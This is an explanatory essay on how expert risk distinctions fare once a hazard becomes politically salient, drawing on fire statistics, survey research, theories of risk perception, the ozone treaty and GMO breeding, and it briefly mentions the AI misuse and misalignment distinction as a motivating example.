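# What happens to technical risk distinctions once a hazard becomes a mass political issue

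## What is a technical risk distinction, and what can politics do to it?

A technical risk distinction is a line that experts draw between kinds of hazard because the kinds have different causes or need different controls. Engineers, toxicologists and regulators draw such lines routinely, mostly out of public view. Occasionally a hazard becomes a mass political issue, when newspapers cover it, candidates campaign on it, and millions of people form an opinion about it. That happened to genetically modified crops, nuclear waste, vaccines and climate change, and it is now happening to artificial intelligence. Many AI specialists separate misuse (harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system) from misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims or taking actions that its developers did not intend). Whether such distinctions last once the public and the parties get involved depends more on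 politics than on engineering, and "last" needs a careful definition.

### Why experts divide hazards

House fires are an example. The U.S. Fire Administration, the federal agency that collects American fire statistics, estimates that in 2023 fires caused by electrical malfunctions killed 305 people in residential buildings and deliberately set fires killed 290. The numbers of fires do not differ greatly either. The agency's *Residential Building Fire Causes (2014-2023)* gives 23,700 for electrical malfunction, and its *Residential Building Intentional Fire Trends (2014-2023)* gives 17,200 for deliberate fires. The death toll alone gives little reason to distinguish the two.

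A risk distinction is useful when its two sides need different controls, as arson and electrical fires do. Against arson, the U.S. Fire Administration's *Protecting Homes Against Arson* (2013) recommends motion-activated lights, dead bolts, boarding up vacant houses and a neighbourhood watch. None of these stops a wire from sparking inside a wall. For that, the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Preventing Home Fires* suggests having an electrician install an arc fault circuit interrupter, which protects against early sparking that ordinary breakers do not respond to. If a town treated every fire as arson, it would spend money on lighting while people continued to die in fires caused by old wiring.

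Separating arson from bad wiring makes sense when planning prevention, but the distinction matters much less once a house is alight. Smoke alarms and sprinklers work however the fire began, so it makes sense to treat the two causes together when fitting alarms. According to the arson guide, having both alarms and sprinklers cuts the likelihood of death by more than 82 percent.

Experts also have to choose which difference to classify by. If someone burns down a building with a match, the fire is both intentional and open-flame. Under the U.S. Fire Administration's *USFA Structure Fire Cause Methodology*, analysts put each fire in the highest category that fits it on a ranked list. "Intentional" ranks above "open flame", so they classify this fire as intentional. *A Scale of Risk* (Gardoni and Murphy, 2014) offers a way to think about that choice by adding a third dimension, the source of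 the risk, to a common definition that covers the probability of harm and its consequences. Arson and faulty wiring have similar death tolls but very different sources. Finding the source takes work, though. Another 560 people died in 2023 in fires whose cause was still under investigation, nearly as many as in the arson and electrical categories together.

### What salience is, and how researchers measure it

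Salience is how much attention a matter gets from the public, the press and politicians at a given time. Researchers have long relied on one open-ended survey question to measure public attention, which Gallup (2026) words as "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?"

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, pointed out that this question mixes two things, how much people care about an issue and how badly they think it is going. In his model a person $i$ gives issue $j$ a weight $b_{ij}$, wants policy or conditions to be at $S_{ij}$, and finds them at $Q_j$. The issue is an "important problem" for that person to the degree

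$$IP_{ij} = b_{ij}\,|S_{ij} - Q_j|^x$$

where $x$ allows the effect of distance to be non-linear. The respondent then names whichever issue has the largest $IP$. It follows that someone can care a great deal about fire safety and never mention it, because fire safety is going fine. It also follows that mentions of fire can collapse while nobody's view of fire has changed, because a recession has pushed the economy to the top.

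Asking about the most important "issue" instead of "problem" does not fix this. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that the two wordings drew strikingly similar answers and concluded that an effective measure of importance "remains elusive". But Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, found more concern about global warming and the environment with a new version of the question than with the standard one. A low score on the standard question is therefore weak evidence that people don't care.

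Researchers also count news stories in a fixed set of outlets to measure press attention, and bills introduced to measure legislators' attention. These measures can differ widely from the polls. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts fewer than 200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2023, and its *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 634 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, reports more than 1,500 in the 2026 session. Yet in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table for 2026, about 1% of Americans named the advancement of computers and technology, compared with 26% who named the government.

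Bill counts also depend on which bills the counter includes. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) cites a tally, limited to bills aimed at the private sector, that rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025. A total doesn't show whether anyone is distinguishing between hazards. When the University of Florida Public Utility Center's *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026) grouped 2025 bills by theme, 223 dealt with public-sector governance and 72 with child safety, two subjects that have little in common except their connection to AI.

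Salience can differ by party. In February 2026, Gallup found that 24% of independents and 19% of Republicans named government as the top problem, while a much larger share of Democrats did. This is a difference in what people pay attention to, and they may still hold the same beliefs about any particular hazard.

### Four outcomes for a distinction

If house fires became the big issue of an election, the distinction between arson and faulty wiring might survive. In that case, voters and reporters would keep treating them as separate problems, and the resulting law would pay for both patrols and wiring inspections.

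The line might also blur, meaning that people treat hazards that experts separate as if they were one, in opinion, speech or law. A "Stop the Fires Act" that funded only patrols would blur the line between arson and bad wiring. Redrawing means that politicians or the public replace the expert line with another that serves a political purpose. If one party is campaigning against landlords, the line that matters may become the one between rented and owner-occupied homes, with arson and bad wiring on both sides.

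The remaining outcome is partisan sorting, in which views on a hazard come to follow party membership. For example, voters of one party start to worry about arson and voters of the other don't. Sorting can accompany survival, blurring or redrawing, because it concerns who holds which view rather than where the line is drawn.

Spillover is the spread of an attitude from one hazard or product to others in the same group. It is easy to mistake for blurring. For example, news about burning e-bikes might put a shopper off cordless drills even if the shopper knows that the batteries differ. The attitude would then have spread without blurring the distinction.

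### An invented survey

Blurring and sorting are different effects, so it is a mistake to group them together as "politicisation", as people tend to do. The difference is clear in an example with invented numbers. Suppose a pollster asks 100 supporters of Party X and 100 supporters of Party Y whether they worry about arson and whether they worry about faulty wiring. Fires then dominate the news for a year, and the pollster asks again. The last two columns show two possible results of the second survey.

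| Invented data | Before | After, with blurring alone | After, with sorting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party X, worried about arson | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Party Y, worried about arson | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Party X, worried about wiring | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Party Y, worried about wiring | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Everyone, worried about arson | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Everyone, worried about wiring | 40% | 60% | 60% |
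| Everyone, same answer to both questions | 52% | 96% | 52% |

At the start, a person's answer about arson does not predict their answer about wiring. Out of every 100 people, 16 worry about both and 36 about neither, so 52 give the same answer twice by chance. With blurring alone, 58 worry about both, 38 worry about neither, and only 4 answer the two questions differently. The correlation between the answers rises from zero to about 0.92, while the parties remain identical. With sorting alone, the parties move 40 points apart on arson, but the correlation between the two answers stays at zero.

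In both versions of the future, 60% of all people worry about arson and 60% worry about wiring. A newspaper reader who saw only those totals could not tell which version had happened.

Baldassarri and Gelman (2008), in *Partisans without Constraint*, use colours and shapes to make a similar point. Half of a population can prefer green and half can prefer circles, whether or not they are the same half. Across 47 issues in American election surveys from 1972 to 2004, they found that the average correlation between an opinion and party identification rose by 0.05 a decade, while the average correlation between pairs of opinions rose by only 0.02. They interpret this as voters dividing between parties that had moved apart, without their opinions becoming much more tightly linked to one another. These were broad issues like abortion and health insurance, not kinds of a single hazard, so the study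 is evidence that voters can sort by party faster than their opinions become linked, but it is not direct evidence about blurring.

Suppose Party X rises to 80% on both hazards and Party Y stays at 40% on both, with the two answers still unrelated within each party. Across everyone, the share giving the same answer twice climbs to 60%, and the correlation to about 0.17, purely because party membership affects both answers. A pollster looking for blurring therefore has to compare the answers within each party.

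### What counts as evidence

Survey answers that move together are the obvious sign of blurring, but they are fairly weak evidence on their own because a person may worry about arson and wiring for two separate, sensible reasons. Questions about remedies are a better test. If people who once said "call an electrician" about old wiring now say "more patrols" about every fire, they have stopped using the distinction. A party gap that widens over time on the same question is evidence of sorting. If the distinction has been redrawn, answers will group along a new line, such as rented versus owned. To show that a distinction has survived, the old pattern must hold while salience rises, because otherwise the distinction hasn't been tested.

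A statute's definitions and duties matter more than its title, because a law can have one umbrella name and separate rules underneath. The U.S. Fire Administration similarly combines scores of detailed causes of fire into 16 groups, and those into 8 broader ones, to give readers a first picture. It also keeps the record of each fire, so anyone can separate the groups again. A law blurs a distinction when it imposes one control on hazards that need different ones. It redraws a distinction when its definition depends on a feature with no bearing on cause or control. Party-line votes are evidence of sorting among legislators, but not necessarily among their voters.

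Researchers can count how often press reports distinguish "arson" from "electrical fire" rather than writing only "fires", and how often stories about one hazard propose the remedy for the other. These counts are evidence about how journalists write, but readers may still make a distinction that their newspaper has dropped.

To tell what politics has done to a distinction, we need to know how well people understood it before. The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission warns householders not to confuse arc fault interrupters, which guard against fire, with ground fault interrupters, which guard against electric shock. If a survey after a wiring scare found that most people mixed them up, it would be rash to blame the scare, because most people probably never knew the difference.

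A low correlation between people's opinions before a hazard becomes a political issue doesn't prove that they knew the technical distinction. Baldassarri and Gelman attribute the weak correlation between Americans' opinions partly to lack of interest in politics. Someone who has never thought about wiring may give scattered answers that look like careful distinctions in a table. If those answers start to agree as attention rises, that person may have formed a crude opinion for the first time rather than lost a more precise one. A distinction can also disappear from an agency's rules, where it mattered, without the public ever having heard of it.

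### When the experts' line is a bad one

The experts may not have drawn the line in the right place. Morgan, Florig and colleagues argue in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* (2000) that grouping hazards into categories requires value choices, which can have important effects on which risks rank highest. The ranking also depends on its purpose. According to the National Academies' *A Risk-Characterization Framework for Decision-Making at the Food and Drug Administration* (2011), science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency noted in 1990 that ranking risks would probably give a different order from ranking the actions to reduce them, since a grave risk may be very expensive to reduce while a small one may be reduced cheaply.

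Estimates of electrical fires show how much a count can depend on where the category's boundary is drawn. For 2015 to 2019, the U.S. Fire Administration's yearly estimates average about 24,400 residential fires from electrical malfunction. *Home Fires Caused by Electrical Distribution and Lighting Equipment* (Campbell 2022), a summary of work for the National Fire Protection Association, gives 32,620 home fires a year for the same period. The *AFCI* page of NEMA, the trade association of electrical manufacturers, attributes over 40,000 fires a year to home wiring and components, and promotes the arc fault interrupter as a safeguard. Each figure may be right for its own category and years. But the largest comes from the group whose industry sells the safeguard, and it is not obvious that the public would be worse informed if it didn't adopt that group's boundary.

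Expert categories can also hide a hazard. The software company ESO (2026) found only 19 electric-vehicle and e-bike fires in its annual fire review, and said this was probably an undercount because the national reporting system had no code for them. The government retired that system in 2026, and its replacement has a standard classification for electrical storage. Until then, people who complained about e-bike fires as a separate problem were right to make a distinction that the official forms lacked.

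## Why would mass attention change how people group risks?

Psychologists and political scientists have several explanations for what happens when a hazard gets mass attention. They developed most of these for other purposes, such as explaining why people fear nuclear power more than cars, so the explanations don't directly predict what happens to risk distinctions. Some explain why people blur the distinctions but don't address political parties, while others explain party divisions in general, over taxes as much as over hazards.

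### Dread and the unknown

The psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) is the classic review of how people judge hazards. Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on many qualities, such as whether exposure is voluntary and how soon the harm appears. The ratings fell mostly along two dimensions. "Dread risk" is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. "Unknown risk" is high for hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects and poorly understood. Lay people's judgements of risk follow dread closely, while experts' judgements follow expected deaths.

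In an early survey of 30 hazards, whose respondents included students and members of the League of Women Voters, nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality. The same people considered X-rays, another source of radiation, more voluntary, more familiar and less dreadful. They separated the two by how they felt about each, whereas a radiation specialist would want to know the dose first.

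On Slovic's account, people should group hazards by how they feel, whatever their causes. They might well keep arson and faulty wiring separate, because someone sets an arson fire deliberately. Mass attention matters because vivid coverage can make a familiar hazard feel dreadful or strange, which leads people to group it with others that already feel that way. Slovic's dimensions give no reason to expect people to sort risks along party lines, since a frightening hazard should frighten both parties.

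### How alarm spreads

Slovic also worked with Kasperson, Renn and others on a broader account, *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), of why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause enormous public reactions. They compare society to a stereo receiver, which strengthens some signals and filters out others. Scientists, agencies, journalists, activists and groups of friends act as "amplification stations". Each receives information about a hazard, keeps part of it, attaches values or images to it, and passes it on.

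Amplification happens first as information spreads, when heavy coverage, open disagreement among experts, dramatic language and loaded symbols can each increase alarm. It happens again as people interpret the event, using mental shortcuts and the views of their peers, and consider whether it is a sign of further danger. A small accident in a genetics laboratory may cause more public disturbance than a train wreck that kills many people, because everyone understands trains but people may take the laboratory accident as a sign that nobody is in control.

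The consequences then spill over to other companies and technologies. After Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, then fell by more than 25%. Kasperson and colleagues also suggest that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant may have increased concern about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering, though the cheese case is much better documented. Even in that case, the spillover need not have involved any blurring of distinctions between risks.

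This process affects experts too. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain. The agency knew that emissions from leaded petrol were also a significant source of exposure, but it concentrated on food and groundwater because the public was intensely worried about them. Journalists and politicians therefore heard about tainted food and water from the start but not about the air, so one of the experts' own categories of exposure was already missing when the public debate began.

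Amplification therefore predicts spillover and some blurring among hazards that share a name, an industry or an image. On sorting, Kasperson and colleagues write that views typically polarize once a risk becomes central to a campaign or a conflict between social groups, and then resist new information. They don't explain which risks become central in this way. They call their work a "fledgling conceptual framework", which is fair, because it allows public concern to weaken as well as strengthen, as with indifference to indoor radon, so almost any reaction fits it after the event.

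### Simple questions and new decision-makers

*The Two Faces of Issue Voting* (Carmines and Stimson, 1980) separates "easy" issues from "hard" ones. Easy issues are symbolic, concern ends more than means, and have long been on the political agenda, while hard issues are technical and concern means. For the 1972 US presidential election, the paper uses racial desegregation as the easy issue and withdrawal from Vietnam as the hard one. People who voted on Vietnam tended to be politically sophisticated, but those who voted on desegregation were no more sophisticated than people who didn't vote on issues at all, because a gut response was enough.

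Technical distinctions between risks are almost always hard to judge without technical knowledge. To win a mass audience, a campaigner needs a question that people can answer without that knowledge, such as "are you for or against it?" If this easy question replaces the hard one, the distinction blurs. Voters can then sort into sides quickly, since they only need to know which answer their side gives.

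Experts' arguments about AI give an idea of how a hard issue looks before it gets mass attention. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Among the pairs of opposed arguments about whether AI could destroy humanity, 82% truly contradicted each other, mainly over forecasts and what causes what. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. The debate over AI companions turned more on values and on what counts as real human connection, so it is much closer to an easy issue. These are well-informed guests on a single podcast, and an election campaign could divide people along quite different lines.

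Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), also consider who decides. Their term "policy image" means the common public picture of an issue, including its emotional tone, and a "venue" is an institution with authority over the issue. In the 1950s, American nuclear power had a positive image and was overseen by a small group of supporters, mainly in the Atomic Energy Commission and one joint committee of Congress. Critics who lost there went to other committees, state regulators and the courts. Each new venue gave them another place to make their case, which made the image more negative, and the worsening image gave more institutions a reason to step in.

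Fine distinctions are easiest to keep in small expert venues, where the people who drew them write the rules. A legislature or a court has its own categories, such as who has jurisdiction or who is liable, and may redraw the distinctions to fit them. On this account, blurred or redrawn distinctions should appear in law soon after an issue moves to a new venue, but people would sort by party only if that venue is partisan. A city council with no party labels, for example, could blur the distinction between arson and faulty wiring without dividing people.

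### Taking cues from leaders

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) is the standard account of how parties come to divide. Most people, on his account, know little about most issues and take their opinions from political elites. A message changes someone's mind only if the person receives it and then accepts it:

$$P(\text{change}) = P(\text{reception}) \times P(\text{acceptance} \mid \text{reception})$$

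People who follow politics closely receive more messages. They are also better at noticing when a message doesn't come from their own side, and so at rejecting it.

Some invented numbers show what this implies. Suppose attentive people have a 90% chance of receiving a warning about faulty wiring and inattentive people have a 20% chance. Anyone who receives it has an 80% chance of accepting it from their own leaders and a 10% chance of accepting it from the other party's. If the leaders of both parties give the warning, 72% of attentive people and 16% of inattentive people take it up, and there is no party gap. If only Party X's leaders give it, the figures among attentive people are 72% in Party X and 9% in Party Y, a gap of 63 points. Among inattentive people the gap is only 14 points. (Zaller's full model lets acceptance vary with attention too, which would widen the difference.)

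If voters follow cues from party leaders, they should divide along party lines when those leaders disagree, with the widest gap among the best informed. Those cues would lead voters to blur hazards together only if the leaders themselves did so. If both parties' leaders insisted that arson and wiring were separate problems and argued only about the money, voters would divide by party but still distinguish between the two hazards.

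Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025), in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, argue that Republicans and Democrats have polarized across whole policy domains rather than on individual issues. If voters adopt a party's position on a whole domain, their views on every hazard in it will move together. This is another reason to look for blurred risk distinctions within each party.

Recent evidence fits the idea that leaders are further apart than their followers. *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians* (Kotz, Giese and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 714 politicians and 18,281 citizens in eight countries, not including the United States. On a seven-point scale of belief in human-caused climate change, the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning respondents was 0.56 points among citizens and 1.32 among politicians. Right-leaning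 politicians were less convinced than right-leaning citizens, at 4.53 against 4.89. This would be odd if politicians merely echoed their voters, but the survey covers a single period, so it can't establish that the politicians moved first.

### What campaigners and companies gain

Zaller takes the cues as given, but somebody chooses them, and campaigners and companies often have reasons to care where a category ends. A campaigner who opposes a whole industry gains by merging its products, because fear of the worst one then spreads to the rest. A company whose product is safer than its competitors' gains by splitting the category. The company with the most dangerous product gains by merging it again and talking about the industry's average. The political scientist William Riker called the general skill "heresthetic", the art of winning by changing the dimensions along which people see a choice.

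Such attempts sometimes fail. The French cheesemakers had good reason to want shoppers to distinguish between the two countries' cheeses, but shoppers stopped buying anyway.

The strategic explanation is the most flexible. It predicts that the line between two risks will blur when the side with the larger audience gains by merging them, and will be sharpened or redrawn when that side gains by separating them. It also predicts sorting when one party's supporters or donors stand to gain from a particular line. Its weakness is that nearly every category benefits somebody, so an analyst can almost always find a beneficiary afterwards. Better evidence would be a company or party that changes how it categorizes a risk when its interests change but the science doesn't.

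### Cultural cognition and the climate survey

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, argues in his theory of cultural cognition that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of the groups they identify with. "Hierarchical individualists" respect rank and dislike collective interference. They tend to doubt environmental risks because accepting them would justify restrictions on business. "Egalitarian communitarians" distrust commerce and industry and readily believe that both are dangerous.

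Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, tested this against a simpler idea, that people underrate climate change because they don't understand the science. A representative sample of 1,540 American adults rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, took a science quiz and answered 14 mathematical word problems. If the simpler idea were right, people with better scores would worry more, and the gap between the cultural groups would shrink as scores rose.

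Concern fell very slightly as science literacy rose (a correlation of -0.05) and as numeracy rose (-0.09). Average concern differed widely between the cultural groups, at 3.15 among hierarchical individualists and 7.4 among egalitarian communitarians. As combined literacy and numeracy scores rose, concern rose slightly among egalitarian communitarians (0.08) and fell slightly among hierarchical individualists (-0.12), so the gap was wider among people with higher scores.

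These correlations are tiny. Even at the largest, -0.12, the scores account for less than 1.5% of the variation (the correlation squared). The big result is the 4.25-point gap between the groups. The widening is interesting mainly because the ignorance theory predicts the opposite.

Kahan and colleagues explain it by what a belief costs. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but it may matter a lot to their friends. Someone at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City who frets about warming might find colleagues avoiding them, so it makes sense for them to believe what the colleagues believe, and a clever person is better at finding reasons. The researchers call this their best provisional understanding and say that it needs experiments. (Kahan's group had also run one on the HPV vaccine.)

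The survey found the same pattern for nuclear power. The groups divided, and the division was wider among people with higher scores. Cultural cognition therefore predicts that people will bundle climate change and nuclear accidents, accepting or rejecting both risks, because controls on either hazard restrict industry. It predicts this even though the two have little in common physically, and a person who worries more about one could sensibly worry less about the other, since nuclear plants emit very little carbon.

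The survey wasn't designed to test that prediction about blurring. It measured gaps between groups, which are evidence of sorting by worldview. This isn't quite partisan sorting, because the average member of each group was an independent who only leaned towards a party. The survey's use of a single "how much risk" question is relevant to blurring, though. The researchers chose it because answers to such questions correlate highly with people's more specific factual beliefs about a hazard. If so, many people's detailed beliefs are tied to a general feeling for or against it, which would make fine distinctions hard to maintain.

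### Six topics, and only some of them polarized

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, examined whether the pattern holds for other topics, using the 2006 and 2010 waves of the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. For each of six topics, they estimated how strongly conservatism predicted a person's belief and whether the link was stronger among people with more education. They measured education by highest qualification, whether the person had taken science courses, and score on a science quiz from 0 to 11. Because they ran many tests, they discussed only results that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

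| Topic | People in main model | Did belief differ by political identity? | Was the political gap wider with more education? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | 985 | Yes | Yes, on all three measures |
| Human evolution | 2,058 | Yes | Yes, on all three measures |
| Big Bang | 2,058 | Yes | Yes for qualifications and science courses |
| Climate change | 141 | Yes | Yes for science courses and quiz score |
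| Nanotechnology | 832 | No | No |
| GM food | 835 | No | No |

For climate, each extra point on the quiz widened the predicted gap between extremely liberal and extremely conservative people by about 0.57 points on the scale of concern. That is a large effect to infer from 141 people. The question was also poor, because it told respondents to assume that climate change was happening and then asked how concerned they were.

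The results for GM food matter most here because they suggest that education doesn't polarize people about every controversial technology. Conservatism was strongly linked to views on evolution but had no clear link to willingness to eat GM food, and that contrast is solid. The finding that education didn't widen the political gap over GM food is less certain. The estimate for the quiz score was close to zero, but its margin of error extends about as far as the effect found for evolution. The GM question also covered only eating the food, so it didn't measure concern about ecological damage.

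Drummond and Fischhoff offer several explanations for the polarization on the four topics. Educated people may be better at defending what they want to believe, or more confident than their knowledge justifies. They may also be more likely to know which side their political or religious community has taken. This explanation is close to Zaller's, and it doesn't require anyone to reason badly. At the time of the surveys, neither side had made GM food its cause, so people had no community position on it to know.

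### Does skill at reasoning make people more partisan?

Kahan goes further than Zaller, arguing that able people use their ability to protect their group's beliefs. The best-known evidence is an experiment reported in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic, 2017). Participants read a table of results from an imaginary study of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 improved and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 improved and 21 got worse. A hasty reader sees the 223 and concludes that the cream works, but working out the rates shows that 75% of patients improved with the cream and 84% improved without it.

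Other participants saw the same kind of table, but about gun control instead of the cream. Numerate people did better than others only when the right answer suited their politics.

This result has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test on 2,355 Americans from a high-quality national panel, using the original numbers and five political topics. They registered their plan in advance and checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics. But more numerate people did better whether or not the answer suited them, and the estimated interaction between numeracy and political fit was almost zero (0.002). On gun control, the topic of the original experiment, political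 bias was large among less numerate people and close to zero among more numerate people.

Most earlier attempts at replication had also failed. Stagnaro and colleagues count six failures, three mixed results and one independent success, in Australia. One of the failures, Ballarini and Sloman's *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (2017), found motivated reasoning in general, but no more of it among numerate people. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, found no extra polarization among highly numerate Europeans. Maguire and colleagues, in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in how they read data on masks, lockdowns, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine, although the parties were in dispute over all four.

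*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) also raises the conceptual objection that the mechanism Kahan describes involves motivation to reason but no motivated reasoning. Someone who stops at a hasty answer because they like it is being lazy rather than distorting the evidence. More recent work also suggests that the effects are small. In *Mind over bias* (2025), 504 people in the UK rated news messages, and the tendency to stop and reflect was only weakly linked to bias. On political topics, reflection was more likely to be associated with less bias than with more.

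The 2025 review *From political to democratic sophistication* still reports that politically sophisticated people are especially prone to motivated reasoning. The survey pattern is more robust than the experimental result. *Tracking Public Beliefs About Anthropogenic Climate Change* found similar interactions between education and party in most of the American surveys it covered. Agreement with scientists rose with education among Democrats and independents, but stayed level or fell among Republicans. However, Kotz and colleagues found no such interaction in their eight countries. They recorded only whether people had a university education, a cruder measure than a science quiz, but a sample of almost 19,000 should have been large enough to show a sizeable effect.

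The widening gap on climate therefore looks real in the United States but may not appear in other countries. People do favour their own side when they read evidence, but there is only weak support for the claim that skilled reasoners do so more. That claim isn't needed to explain the widening gap, because Zaller's model predicts the same pattern from attention alone. Which explanation is right matters for anyone trying to keep a risk distinction in use. Explaining the distinction more clearly could backfire if skilled reasoners bend evidence to suit their group. If they have mostly just heard what their leaders think, a clear explanation should do no harm, though it may do little good until those leaders change what they say.

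### The ozone layer

Any of these explanations must also account for why the ozone layer got a great deal of attention without dividing the American parties as climate change later did. In 1974, chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported the "hole" over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut CFCs in the Montreal Protocol. President Ronald Reagan, a Republican, supported the treaty, and the Senate approved it 83 to 0.

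Kasperson and colleagues, writing that same year, list the news about CFCs as an event with a potentially high signal value, meaning that people could take it as a sign that "a new and possibly catastrophic risk has emerged". Ozone depletion was invisible, new, global and linked to skin cancer, so it would rank high on Slovic's dimensions of dread and unknown risk. Campaigners also had a very simple image for it, a hole in a shield. The case is therefore good evidence that neither fear nor simplicity is enough to divide voters by party.

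Cultural cognition explains this case less well, because the treaty was an international restriction on industry, which the theory predicts hierarchical individualists would resist. Kahan can reply that a hazard divides people only once it has acquired a cultural meaning, and that this one never did. That may be right, but then something outside the theory has to explain why some hazards acquire such a meaning and others don't.

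Elite cues fit better, since leaders of both parties gave much the same one, though they could have disagreed. In 1987 newspapers reported that Reagan's interior secretary, Donald Hodel, had suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative to a treaty, which drew ridicule. In 1995 the House Republican whip, Tom DeLay, backed a bill to repeal the phase-out, but it failed. Strategy helps explain why the leaders agreed. A handful of companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could hope to sell the substitutes. Johnson Wax had dropped CFCs from its sprays in 1975 and advertised the fact, as companies do when they gain by splitting a category. Coal and oil producers had no comparable substitute to sell. However, this evidence comes mostly from politicians and companies, and the Senate's unanimous vote doesn't prove that voters agreed.

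The Montreal Protocol kept the experts' distinctions. It weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, with CFC-11 at 1 and the fire-extinguishing gas halon 1301 at 10, and set different controls for CFCs and halons. In ordinary conversation, people often missed a much bigger distinction. Bostrom, Morgan and colleagues, in *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* (1994), found that Americans tended to confuse ozone depletion with the greenhouse effect. It's hard to be sure that attention caused the confusion, because few people had known about either problem beforehand. Still, people blurred the two risks even though the political parties had not divided over them.

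The explanations differ most in when they expect the parties to divide, and in what would count as evidence against them.

| Explanation | Blurring | Partisan sorting | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread and the unknown | Likely if the hazards feel alike | No reason to expect it | People merge hazards that feel very different |
| Social amplification | Likely among hazards with a shared name, image or industry, along with spillover | Likely once the hazard is central to a campaign | Heavy, alarming coverage leaves neighbouring products untouched |
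| Easy and hard issues | Likely, as "for or against" crowds out causes and controls | Possible, and quick, because it takes no expertise | The public keeps a technical line through years of campaigning |
| Policy image and venue | Likely in law, after decisions leave a specialist body; redrawing is also likely | Only if the new venue is partisan | Legal categories change while the image and the decision-makers stay the same |
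| Elite cues | Only if leaders merge the hazards | Likely if leaders disagree, most of all among attentive voters | Voters divide before their leaders do |
| Cultural cognition | Likely if controls on the hazards offend the same values | Likely along worldviews, and by party where the two overlap | People with opposed worldviews accept the same limits on industry |
| Strategy | Depends on whether the stronger side gains by merging or splitting | Likely if one party's supporters gain from a particular line | Campaigners keep to a line that costs them support |

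## Why did so many kinds of plant breeding end up under the one word "GMO"?

Genetically modified food, like the ozone layer, got a great deal of public attention without dividing American voters by party, but the experts' distinctions held up much worse than they had for ozone. Most plant scientists judge a new crop by its traits, such as whether it makes a toxin or survives a weedkiller, because the traits determine what can go wrong. Shoppers, campaigners and many laws instead classify crops by whether they are "GMOs" (genetically modified organisms), which depends on how they were made.

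### From crossing to gene editing

All plant breeding changes genes. A breeder who crosses two plants shuffles thousands of genes at once and then spends years selecting among the offspring. Nothing guarantees that the result is safe to eat. In *Product, not process!* (2017), Giovanni Tagliabue, an independent Italian researcher, describes a squash, a celery and a potato called the Lenape that came from traditional breeding and turned out to be harmful.

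Mutagenesis is cruder than crossing. Breeders expose seeds or cells to radiation or chemicals that scramble DNA at random. Tagliabue (2016) explains in *The necessary “GMO” denialism and scientific consensus* that most of the plants die or come out badly deformed. Breeders then search the survivors for a useful new trait. They have produced thousands of varieties this way, including Creso, an Italian wheat used to make spaghetti.

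Transgenesis inserts a gene from a species the plant could never cross with, such as a bacterium. Cisgenesis inserts one from a species the plant could cross with, so a breeder might have got a similar result by conventional breeding, given enough time.

Gene editing uses a protein, most often CRISPR-Cas9, that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Specialists divide editing into three kinds by what happens after the cut. In SDN-1, the cell repairs the cut by itself and leaves a small mutation. In SDN-2, the scientist supplies a template, and the cell copies a specific small change from it. SDN-3 inserts a whole new gene, which may come from an unrelated species. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) reports that 92% of reported edits in plants are SDN-1 and 2.7% are SDN-2, and that standard laboratory tests generally can't distinguish either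 from a natural mutation. An SDN-1 plant can therefore be much more like an irradiated plant than like an SDN-3 plant.

### Why the law started with the technique

Scientists were the first to single out genetic engineering as a hazard. *Governance of Gene-edited Plants* (Kuzma, 2022) traces the American history from the early 1970s, when molecular biologists learned to splice DNA from different organisms. Some worried about passing genes from dangerous microbes to laboratory workers. They paused part of their research, met at Asilomar in California in 1975, and agreed on rules for containing the experiments. A rule based on technique made sense then, because the danger they feared was in the laboratory and there were no products to examine.

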